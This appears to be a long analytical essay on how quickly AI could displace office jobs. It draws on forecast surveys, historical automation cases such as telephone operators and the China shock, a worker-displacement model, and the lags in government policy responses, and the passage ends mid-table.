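AI Impacts has asked large numbers of published AI researchers about two milestones. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. The prediction-market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* lists the median dates:

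| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2048 | 2116 | 68 years |

Both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them, so the gap is not a prediction that employers will take 70 years or more to put capable AI to work. AI that can do every task can do every occupation, so consistent answers would put the two dates close together. AI Impacts asked different participants about each milestone, and wrote in a post on the 2023 survey that the questions "got very different answers". The gap therefore comes at least partly from the wording. "Any occupation" probably leads people to picture the hardest jobs to automate in a way that "every task" doesn't.

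The dates also depend on how researchers process the answers. Each participant gives three pairs of years and probabilities. To turn these into one date, researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A median as late as 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

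LEAP's definition of AGI has a different weakness as evidence about jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. The definition covers only non-physical work and lets AI cost up to five times as much as a person. Few employers would replace anyone at five times the cost, so job losses could start well after "AGI" arrives. They could also start long before it, because the definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every non-physical occupation.

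### What company leaders say

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. AIMultiple, a technology research site, lists this as 50% by 2030, alongside investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction of a 50% loss by 2027. Amodei's range starts on the day he made the statement, so it is a deadline that includes both the time before the transition begins and part of the transition itself.

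We can roughly convert the most alarming well-known forecast into a length by treating the 19% employment shortfall among the youngest workers in exposed jobs as the loss reached by June 2026. If the loss reaches half by the end of 2030 and all these jobs eventually go, the transition lasts about 14 years, so even this forecast is compatible with a transition of more than a decade. If the loss stops at half and is 90% complete by the end of 2030, the transition lasts about 7 years.

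AIMultiple gives one of the few explicit estimates of how long the transition could last. Its analyst thinks 90% of the white-collar roles they have examined could already be automated, but that complex business processes could stretch the change to a decade.

People inside AI companies expect far more of AI than other workers do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. This seems to conflict with the finding by Karger and colleagues that experts disagree mainly about AI's effects. The likely reason is that Anthropic's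 staff and the public are much further apart on AI progress than the economists in that study were.

### Track records

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months usually took 6 to 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. By September it had solved 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

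Forecasters didn't always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but that the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

Forecasts about the use of AI have a more mixed record. Most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which were settled by August. The one success was a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Hinton's advice on radiologists and a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a weak sample, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees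 the same pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly came true, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't.

Official job forecasts have been cautious and not very informative. Massenkoff and McCrory noted that the US government's occupational projections have generally been right about direction but little better than extending past trends. Extending trends will fail when a trend breaks, which is the case that matters here.

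Forecasters were very wrong about AI and might be equally wrong about how long the transition takes, depending on which step is holding up job losses. Faster progress than expected shortens the wait if firms are waiting for better models, but changes little if they are waiting for regulators or for a reorganization to finish. The record so far fits this, since the errors were large for mathematics, moderate for AI use and small for jobs. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment yet. But that prediction would have come true before either a 5-year or a 30-year transition starting in 2028, so it is little evidence that the cautious forecasters are right about length.

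### Building a forecast of length

As an example of the procedure, suppose a government wants to know how long the transition will take in American office work. The numbers below are illustrative, and anyone who repeats the exercise should replace them.

The forecast counts people employed in office jobs, not vacancies, and uses the usual thresholds of 10% and 90%. It excludes physical work to avoid guessing when useful robots will arrive.

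Past technological transitions suggest a median length of 20 years, with an 80% chance that the length falls between 9 and 45. Electrification took 25 to 35 years, and the loss of British dock jobs took more than 20. The switch to container cargo took less than 10 years in Britain and Japan, and American railways replaced their steam locomotives in 12. The limits of the range are the median divided and multiplied by 2.25, because errors in forecasting a length are usually proportional to the length.

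**Adjustments for AI.** Each step that AI makes faster or slower gets a multiplier:

| Step | Multiplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | 0.7 | Offices have no line shafts to remove, but computers also needed little rebuilding and spread no faster than electricity |
| Installation | 0.9 | AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into a firm |
| Reliability | 1.0 | Models should handle most text tasks by 2030, but people will still check much of the output |
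| Law and liability | 1.2 | Some office work needs a licensed professional to sign it |

The reliability row uses *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which projects that by 2030 models will complete 88% to 97% of most text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable standard. That standard is low, so the multiplier isn't below 1. The four multipliers combine to about 0.76, which lowers the median to 15 years. Multiplying them is a shortcut because the steps overlap, so the factor of 2.25 rises to 2.5, giving a range of 6 to 38 years.

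The length of the transition may depend on when it starts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it starts by 2030. If an early start would mostly reflect fast AI progress, the median length could be 12 years for an early start and 18 for a later one. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts like this one among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because only one of the two starts will happen.

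**The distribution.** With a lognormal distribution for each start, meaning that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, the probabilities are:

| Length | Starts by 2030 | Starts later | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 11% | 4% | 7% |
| 5 to 10 years | 29% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 to 20 years | 36% | 35% | 36% |
| Over 20 years | 24% | 44% | 34% |

The overall median is still about 15 years, but the short end matters most for planning. If AI eventually displaces 30% of office jobs, a 15-year transition displaces 2.2% of office workers a year at its peak, while a 5-year transition displaces 6.6%. The table shows a 7% chance of a transition lasting 5 years or less. Forecasters should calculate the peak separately for each length rather than from an average of the curves, because averaging fast transitions with different start dates produces a slow one that nobody expects.

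**Observations that would change it.** A forecast of length can't be scored for decades, so it should come with earlier signs that would move it:

- The employment gap spreads to workers in their thirties, which would point to a shorter transition.
- Exposed jobs disappear in a recession and don't return in the recovery. This would also point to a shorter one, unless employers then stop cutting until the next recession.
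- New firms built around AI take a tenth of the market in an industry such as insurance within five years, which would suggest that competition can force the pace.
- Many states require a professional to sign AI's work, which would lengthen the transition.

It helps to decide in advance how much each sign should change the forecast. For example, a forecaster might judge that two straight years of more than 50% growth in the total number of jobs displaced is three times as likely if the transition will last under 10 years as if it will last longer. Seeing that growth would then raise the probability of a length under 10 years from 30% to 56%. A larger ratio would be hard to defend, because a few early occupations could produce the same growth even in a long transition.

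## How workers adjust, and what happens when jobs go faster than they can

An occupation can shrink a lot without layoffs. Every year some workers retire, change occupation or stop working, and employers who need fewer people can leave those jobs unfilled. If an occupation loses 5% of its workers a year this way and hires nobody, it halves in about 13.5 years. Retirement alone removes about 2.5% a year when careers last 40 years, and at that rate the occupation takes about 27 years to halve.

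Attrition therefore sets a limit on how fast an occupation can decline without layoffs. Let S be the share of its jobs that eventually go. On a logistic path the occupation shrinks each year by a fraction

S × κ × a × (1 − a) / (1 − S × a)

of the workers it still has. If half the jobs go, the fastest decline is about 0.17κ a year. Attrition of 5% covers that as long as κ is below 0.29, which means a transition of about 15 years or more. Over 30 years the occupation never shrinks by more than 2.5% a year, so employers can go on filling at least half of the posts that fall vacant. Over 5 years it shrinks by 15% a year at its fastest.

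The table shows how many of the lost jobs would end in dismissal if attrition stayed at 5% and employers stopped hiring whenever it fell short:

| Length (10% to 90%) | Occupation loses half its jobs | Occupation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 43% | 78% |
| 10 years | 14% | 64% |
| 15 years | almost none | 53% |
| 30 years | none | 29% |

But attrition probably slows when many occupations shrink together, because people leave an occupation more readily when they have somewhere else to go. After 2022, young Americans in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave them. Attrition also doesn't protect workers whose employer goes out of business because a new firm has taken its customers.

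A hiring freeze shifts the losses from the transition onto people who haven't started work yet, as the guarantees for dockworkers did. How much they lose depends on whether other jobs are growing and how hard those jobs are to enter.

### Who moves into growing jobs

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar studied two periods when new technology raised demand for certain occupations in the United States. Electricity and the assembly line raised demand for factory jobs after 1900, and information technology raised demand for jobs such as scientist and manager after 1980. Displaced workers have to move into growing occupations, so the speed at which people enter those occupations limits how fast an economy can adjust.

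The study uses census records of men aged 16 to 64, covering 201 occupations from 1900 to 1940 and 310 from 1980 to 2019. For the first period, an occupation's exposure is the share of its workers who were in manufacturing in 1900. For the second, it depends on how much the industries that employed those workers spent on information technology. The researchers then compared growth in occupations with more and less exposure:

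| | Manufacturing jobs, from 1900 | Computing jobs, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| When employment pulled ahead | within 20 years | only after 2000 |
| Extra employment after 40 years, per standard deviation of exposure | about 21% | about 13% |
| Relative pay | changed little | rose quickly in the 1980s, then drifted back |
| Growth among men under 30, compared with older men | 21% larger | 124% larger |

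Older men moved into manufacturing jobs almost as readily as younger men, but they barely moved into computing jobs, where the growth came from young people entering the labor market.

Pay in computing jobs rose two decades before employment did. Adão and colleagues conclude that employers wanted more people for these jobs early on and couldn't get them. If the jobs had grown slowly because computers spread slowly, pay would have risen late too.

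They think the reason is how much the new jobs differed from the old ones. They describe each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks and measure the distance between two mixes with

distance = Σ x × ln(x / y)

where x and y are the shares of a given kind of task in the two occupations, and the sum runs over the three kinds. Suppose a farm laborer's work is 60% manual, 30% routine and 10% cognitive, and a machine operator's is 50%, 40% and 10%. The distance from the operator's job to the laborer's is about 0.02. For a programmer whose work is 5% manual, 25% routine and 70% cognitive, it is about 1.2, or 50 times as far.

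In 1980 the occupations that gained most from computers were unusually far from the rest of the economy, while those that gained from factory technology in 1900 were no further away than average. Within the computing period, an occupation one standard deviation further from the others had less than half the usual employment response and a larger rise in pay, although the employment estimate is only marginally significant. Nobody recorded the tasks in 1900, so the researchers had to assume that occupations ranking high on cognitive work in modern data also did so then.

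Their model turns this into a theory of speed. The relative number of workers that a generation supplies to the improved technology changes by

η × (current relative pay) + ψ × (relative pay expected over a career)

The first term applies to everyone. The coefficient η measures how readily people who already have a career switch when pay changes, and it is small when their skills don't transfer. The second term depends on what people expect when they start work, so it matters only for those who enter after the new technology arrives. If η is small, few older workers move, so pay rises further and draws in more young people. The economy then adjusts only as quickly as one generation replaces another.

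With η at zero, the model closely reproduces the computing period. Raising only η, to a very large value, reproduces the manufacturing period. Adão and colleagues also tried cheaper schooling for the young, faster turnover of generations and easier substitution between kinds of worker. None of these produced both a quick move by older workers and flat pay. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the distance between tasks explains the whole difference in η.

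In the model, newcomers replace one worker in 36 each year. At that rate they make up 13% of the workforce after 5 years, 24% after 10 and 57% after 30. A 30-year AI transition could therefore rely mostly on young people choosing different careers. In a 5-year transition, about seven in eight workers at the end would have been working at the start, so existing workers would have to change careers too.

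### Whether AI makes it easier to change jobs

The best argument that older workers can switch occupations is that AI can do the part of a job that used to take years to learn. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this "simplification" and separate it from automation, in which AI does the task itself. They used a long-running survey of Americans' careers to estimate how people acquire skills and choose occupations, then used language models to rate how AI would change each task. Their scenarios for AI progress follow those of Karger and colleagues.

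In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24%. Simplification causes most of the fall in the ratio, because it lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that used to be closed to them. On that evidence, AI's effect on wages looks more like the factory's than the computer's. But less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI. When Althoff and Reichardt allowed for this, the ratio fell by 15% and average wages rose by only 0.3%.

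The model also predicts large falls in administrative jobs and growth in construction and manufacturing. For a financial clerk, becoming an electrician is a bigger change than becoming a loan officer with AI's help, and AI that works through a screen simplifies only part of an electrician's job. The gains vary most among older workers, some of whom happen to have skills and occupations that suit an economy with AI.

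How well workers adjust may depend on how long the transition lasts. If AI takes over one kind of office work at a time, displaced workers can move to another kind, and AI will make the move easier. If it takes over most kinds within a few years, many of the growing jobs will be physical, and mid-career office workers could find them as hard to enter as older men found computing jobs after 1980.

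Young people could adjust to computers because employers were hiring them into the new jobs, but employers now seem to be cutting entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. A young person who wants to supervise AI's work in law or accounting may therefore have no junior job in which to learn how. Young people can still choose another field, as they did when telephone companies automated their switchboards.

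### Telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young women. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened when the company replaced operators with mechanical switches and dial telephones. By 1940 the new system served over half of the American network.

Most smaller cities switched all their subscribers at once, and similar cities often did so years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, followed in March 1939. The researchers could therefore compare cities of 100,000 people or fewer, 261 that had switched by 1940 and about 2,600 that hadn't.

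When a city switched to dial service, the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. That removed about 2% of all jobs held by white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the main group telephone companies hired. Because turnover among operators was high, the loss may have closed off a first job to 10% to 15% of the age groups most affected.

The women who already had the jobs did worse than those who came later. Feigenbaum and Gross linked their census records using family trees from a genealogy site, since many women changed their surname at marriage. By the next census, ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be operators than those from other cities, and less likely to be working at all. Those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations, and older operators were especially likely to have left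 the workforce. A 1933 government survey gives an idea of the first year. Of 78 displaced operators, 18 had gone back to the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to be employed as those who came before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

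This is encouraging for AI, because young people still found work after their city lost most of one occupation almost overnight. But conditions were favorable. The shock took 2% of young women's jobs, while an AI transition of size 20% and length 5 years would displace 4.4% of the whole workforce in a single year. The telephone companies also switched one city at a time, and AT&T took nearly a century to automate fully, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). Where demand for labor was already weak, as in the Great Depression, the job losses outweighed the new jobs.

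### Places and people after Chinese import competition

American factory towns had a harder time in the 2000s. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, and its share of the American market levelled off near its peak around 2010. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson used this plateau to study whether local economies recovered once competition stopped increasing.

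"On the Persistence of the China Shock" finds that the US areas most exposed to Chinese import competition still hadn't recovered by 2019. Import competition had lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55% of the total decline since 2000. For every 100 manufacturing jobs lost, total employment fell by about 86, so other industries made up for few of the losses. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and native-born adults aged 25 to 39. Places with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries did worst.

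The same pattern appears outside trade. Coal-mining regions still had lower employment more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980, and the areas hit hardest by the Great Recession were still behind ten years after it ended. These estimates compare places with each other, so they don't directly measure the national loss. Even with the gains to consumers elsewhere from cheaper goods, trade with China left 6.3% of Americans with lower real incomes, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from SCCEI, a research center at Stanford.

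A later study, *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers as well as places. It found that total employment in the affected areas more than recovered after 2010, but that former factory workers contributed little to the recovery. The new jobs went mostly to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American job. The study calls the adjustment "generational" because many of the new workers had been below working age when the imports arrived.

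The former factory workers mostly stayed employed and in the same area, but they never fully made up their lost earnings. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that people adjusted mainly by leaving work, but that study measured the employment rate of a place, which also depends on people who grew up there or moved in later. That rate was still depressed in 2019 because the population had grown as well.

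Losses after an AI transition could last just as long, and the transition could be much larger. In its peak year, the 5-year transition of size 20% would displace about 2.7% of American adults, while Chinese competition reduced manufacturing employment by the equivalent of 1.54% of the population over two decades. The AI figure is gross, so it includes people who would soon find new work, but the total is far larger than anything these local studies have measured.

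Office workers may have some advantages over factory workers. They tend to be better educated and to live in places with more kinds of employer, and both helped areas recover from Chinese competition. But education helped because growing industries wanted graduates, and AI may reduce that demand.

### A model of displaced workers

None of these cases shows what would have happened if the same jobs had disappeared faster or slower. Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust* tries to isolate the effect of speed by holding the size of a transition fixed. In its model, workers lose routine jobs along a logistic path. Each displaced worker then looks for work and retrains until finding a job in the non-routine sector or giving up for good.

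Let Φ be the yearly flow of newly displaced workers, U the number who are unemployed and retraining, R the number who have found new work, and D the number who have given up. Then

dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + μ) × U

dR/dt = ρ × U

dD/dt = μ × U

The retraining rate ρ is the share of the unemployed who succeed each year, and depends on institutions such as training programs. The discouragement rate μ is the share who give up each year. It rises when the retraining system is crowded and when pay in non-routine jobs is low:

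μ = μ₀ + α₁ × q − α₂ × w, and never below zero

Here w is non-routine pay, which starts at 1 and falls as retrained workers arrive. The ratio q = Φ / (ρU) measures crowding by comparing the number of workers who join the queue each year with the number who leave it for a job.

Levy Yeyati derives four results from this:

- Faster adoption raises peak unemployment.
- It also increases the number of people who give up for good.
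- Non-routine pay is lower during a fast transition because retrained workers arrive sooner. Later it is higher, because fewer workers have made it through retraining.
- Society does best at an intermediate speed, which is slower than the speed firms choose.

The calibrated comparison assumes that AI displaces 35% of workers, that 20% of the unemployed retrain successfully each year, and that the transition speed, κ, is either 0.15 or 1.00. At those speeds, the transition lasts 29 years and 4.4 years, respectively.

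| Outcome | 29-year transition | 4.4-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people still in the labor force at the end | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Share of displaced workers who give up | 19% | 42% |
| Non-routine employment at the end, share of the working-age population | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Non-routine pay at the end, compared with the start | 79.6% | 84.6% |

Judged only by pay, the fast transition looks better in the long run, because wage data leave out people who have given up. The 42% is well above the 26% in Levy Yeyati's other calculation for a 4.4-year transition, so the exact figures depend a good deal on the assumptions.

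In this model, the best speed for society is a κ of 0.36, or a transition of about 12 years. Levy Yeyati compares it with an illustrative market speed of 0.90, or about 5 years. Firms go too fast because each one counts its own savings but not the longer queue, lower pay and permanent exits that its cuts cause for other firms' workers. Better retraining raises the optimal speed because the economy can absorb more displaced workers each year. The optimal speed also rises if new kinds of work appear quickly, and falls if AI displaces more people in total.

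The optimal speed depends on a judgment about how bad it is to leave the labor force. The calibration treats a year of permanent exit as five times as bad as a year of unemployment, not counting lost output. If the two were equally bad, the optimal speed might not be below the market speed. The market speed is assumed rather than measured.

### How high unemployment could go

The equation for U gives a limit on unemployment that needs few other assumptions. When unemployment peaks, it is neither rising nor falling, so the flow of newly displaced workers equals the flow out. That gives

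peak unemployment ≤ peak flow / (ρ + μ)

Suppose that 20% of the unemployed find work each year and 2% give up, so ρ + μ is 0.22. For a transition of size 20%, the limits are:

| Length | Peak flow, share of workers per year | Limit if 22% leave unemployment each year | Actual peak at that rate | Limit if people leave at a rate of 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.4% | 20% | 10% | 4.4% |
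| 30 years | 0.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

These workers would add to ordinary unemployment, which was 4% in November 2026. On the 30-year path, unemployment has time to nearly reach the limit. On the 5-year path, displacement slows before unemployment gets that high, so the peak is only about half the limit.

The time people take to find work affects unemployment as much as the speed of displacement does. If displaced workers find jobs at a rate of 1 a year, they are unemployed for a year on average, and even a 5-year transition adds less than 5 points to the unemployment rate. The calibrated rate of 0.22 means an average of four and a half years, much longer than most people take to find work after an ordinary job loss. That rate would be realistic only if most of the displaced had to train for a different occupation, or if few employers were hiring.

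### Does speed make people give up?

Higher unemployment in a fast transition doesn't automatically mean that more people give up. Suppose the retraining and discouragement rates are both constant. Everyone who is displaced eventually either finds work or gives up, and the two happen in the ratio ρ to μ. So the number who give up is

D = size × μ / (ρ + μ)

The share of displaced workers who give up doesn't depend on the speed of the transition, κ. If unemployed workers find jobs at a rate of 20% and give up at a rate of 2%, 9% of displaced workers give up, whether the transition takes 5 years or 30. A fast transition puts more people out of work at once, but the high unemployment ends sooner, and the total time people spend unemployed is the same.

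Levy Yeyati's second result therefore rests on the discouragement rate rising with speed, and the way the model does this is odd. Multiplying the formula for μ by U gives the number who give up each year. With the calibrated values it is

0.6 × Φ − (0.15 × w − 0.02) × U

At the starting wage, the number who give up is 60% of the newly displaced minus 13% of those already unemployed, so a longer queue reduces it. In the 4.4-year transition, people stop giving up at about the time unemployment peaks, when roughly a tenth of the working-age population is out of work and one would expect discouragement to be worst. More people give up in a fast transition because most of them are displaced before a queue has formed, so the formula subtracts less.

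A follow-up paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), acknowledges that the crowding measure compares a flow with a stock and need not rise with unemployment. It says the crowding that matters comes when displacement is rising sharply. That may be right if people give up mainly when they hear bad news, but it doesn't describe workers who lose heart while waiting in a long line for training.

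A model with a fixed number of training places represents that story more directly. Suppose a country can retrain 1% of its workforce a year, and 5% of the people waiting for a place give up each year. A 30-year transition that displaces 20% of the workforce never displaces more than 0.7% a year, so nobody waits. In a 5-year transition of the same size, the queue grows to nearly 10% of the workforce and clears about 12 years after the midpoint. Almost 4% of the workforce, or nearly one in five of those displaced, give up. Speed does cause permanent harm in this model, but it would do less harm if the country could add places quickly.

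Evidence from outside the model also suggests that crowding makes job loss worse. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that workers who lose their jobs in a recession suffer larger long-run earnings losses than those who lose them in better times. Telephone automation did more harm to young women's employment during the Depression than at other times. Neither finding gives a value for α₁, and unlike in a recession, output might be growing strongly during a fast AI transition.

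The model leaves out several things that could change its results, including the effect of higher output on pay. Automation makes an economy richer, and richer customers buy more of what people in non-routine jobs produce, which raises pay in those jobs. Levy Yeyati omits this effect from the pay equation on the grounds that it is small early in a transition, and says the omission overstates discouragement and the case for slowing adoption. The welfare calculation does count the extra output itself.

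The model also fixes the size of the transition, so the speed of AI adoption doesn't change how many jobs AI eventually takes. Slower adoption would also reduce that number if it gave people time to create new work, or gave firms time to find uses for AI that keep workers involved. An extension of the model lets new tasks appear, but at a pace that doesn't depend on adoption.

Nobody retires in the model either. Its 8-point gap in labor force participation remains after 100 years, by which time everyone who lost a job would have died. In reality, the gap would fade as displaced workers reached retirement age and younger people took their places, as happened in the towns that lost factories. Retirement would also help the slow transition more than the fast one, since many of the workers displaced over 29 years would have been about to retire anyway. So the model probably exaggerates how long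 the harm from a fast transition lasts, but understates how much easier a slow one is while it is happening.

The model's parameters are illustrative. Levy Yeyati takes some from other research and chooses others to give plausible behavior, and leaves the empirical test for later work. That test would compare countries where AI spreads at different speeds, but the data for it hardly exist yet.

### Older workers

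Older people find it harder to recover from losing a job. Levy Yeyati cites studies in which displaced workers over 55 were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than prime-age workers. Older people also train less, with about a third of those aged 60 to 65 taking part in training, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 44. A 58-year-old has good reason not to spend three years learning a new occupation, because few working years would be left to earn back the cost.

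*Too Old to Adjust* divides displaced workers into young and old. The old retrain at 60% of the rate of the young, and their yearly rate of giving up is 3 percentage points higher. An aging workforce does worse in a transition of any given speed, and is hurt more by speeding it up. The optimal κ falls from 0.36 to about 0.28, which lengthens the best transition from about 12 years to 16. Part of that drop comes from assuming that permanent exit is 50% more costly for older workers. The paper's other figures for the optimum don't all agree with 0.28, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact number.

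Aging could also be a reason to hurry, because a country that waits ten years will have an older workforce to retrain. Levy Yeyati calculates how large this benefit of starting earlier must be to outweigh the harm of going fast. With typical values for rich countries, it is only about 2% of that size.

AI seems to be affecting young workers first. Levy Yeyati cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which the unemployment gap between workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 had widened by about 0.6 points since generative AI began to spread. In an extension of the model, displacement falls mainly on younger workers before the midpoint and on older workers after it. If that pattern holds, early figures would make adjustment look easier than it will be later, because younger workers can change careers most easily. Many of today's older workers would retire before displacement reached them in a 30-year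 transition, but in a 5-year transition it would reach them within two or three years of the first large losses among the young.

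## What a short transition leaves time for in policy and oversight

How displaced workers fare depends partly on their government, and governments take time to act. The policy lag is the time between a change in the economy and a working response. Officials have to notice the change, legislators have to agree on what to do, and agencies have to carry it out. In past cases, each step has taken anywhere from a few weeks to several years.

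### Noticing

In March 2020, it was obvious why people were losing their jobs. US states count new unemployment claims every week, and on 26 March the Labor Department reported a record 3.3 million for the week ending five days earlier.

Official statistics can be slow to show changes in employment. The monthly jobs report comes out about three weeks after the week it describes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics then revises it several times. The Bureau's estimates for individual occupations appear only once a year, and each combines surveys from three years, which smooths out a sudden fall in employment. The committee of economists that dates American recessions didn't announce the one that began in December 2007 until December 2008.

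Job losses are easier to establish than whether AI caused them. Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring of young workers is due to AI. A bipartisan pair of senators has been pushing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). An earlier bill, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025, would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter.

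The US WARN Act requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. It doesn't cover hiring freezes, which so far seem to be the main way AI is displacing people.

### Deciding

President Trump declared a national emergency over the pandemic on 13 March 2020. The Senate passed an aid package by 96 votes to none on 25 March, and Trump signed it two days later. The cause was obvious, the aid was temporary, and nobody could blame the people who had lost their jobs.

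Congress is usually slower. It added extra weeks of unemployment benefits in June 2008, seven months after the recession began. Members of Congress began proposing layoff-notice laws in the mid-1970s, but the WARN Act did not pass until 1988.

In 2026, members of Congress introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs, many of which would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Three of them show the range:

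- The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs, for example in construction and child care, as Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains.
- The Make AI Work for Americans Act would set up a federal trust fund for workers and communities, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).
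- The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would raise unemployment benefits, extend them in downturns and pay "transition wages" to displaced workers who retrain, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

None of them is close to becoming law. Committees in the House of Representatives approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none had reached a vote of the full House. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote the same month that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats, who sponsored all three of the bills above, will control the new Congress, but Trump could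 veto anything they pass.

### Carrying out

In 2020, Congress added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. It chose a flat amount because many states ran their benefits on decades-old computer systems that couldn't easily calculate a share of each person's wage. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Some states were paying the extra money by mid-April, but self-employed people, who needed a new program, waited until May or later in some states. Haste also contributed to fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits.

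Building a benefit system from nothing takes years. The Depression began in 1929, Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935, and most states paid their first benefits in 1938 or later. Hiring people directly was much faster. The Civil Works Administration, which President Roosevelt set up in November 1933, employed about 4 million people by the following January, roughly 8% of the labor force.

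Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how a law passed in advance can still fail. Congress created it in 1962 to support and retrain workers who lost their jobs because of tariff cuts. The conditions were so strict that the government approved no workers until 1969. Congress loosened them in 1974, but the authority to admit new workers lapsed in 2022.

One part of the program, wage insurance, has worked well. It tops up the pay of older workers who take a lower-paid job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that it shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters (almost four months) and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. It paid for itself once they counted its effect on taxes and other benefits.

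| Response | From the problem to a law | From the law to its first effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra unemployment pay, 2020 | 2 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Extra weeks of benefits, 2008 | 7 months | about a week |
| Unemployment insurance, 1930s | 6 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Layoff notice, 1970s and 1980s | over 10 years | 6 months |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 | passed in advance | 7 years |

The 2026 bills also allow time for implementation. Under the U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), states would have until January 2028 to meet new minimum standards, such as 26 weeks of benefits that replace about 75% of earlier earnings, up to a cap. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill on the safety of advanced AI, would take longer. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though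 the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

### What fits into 5 years and into 30

The table shows how much of the eventual displacement has happened by the time a response takes effect, if the lag begins at the start of the transition, when 10% has happened.

| Lag | Example | 5-year transition | 30-year transition |
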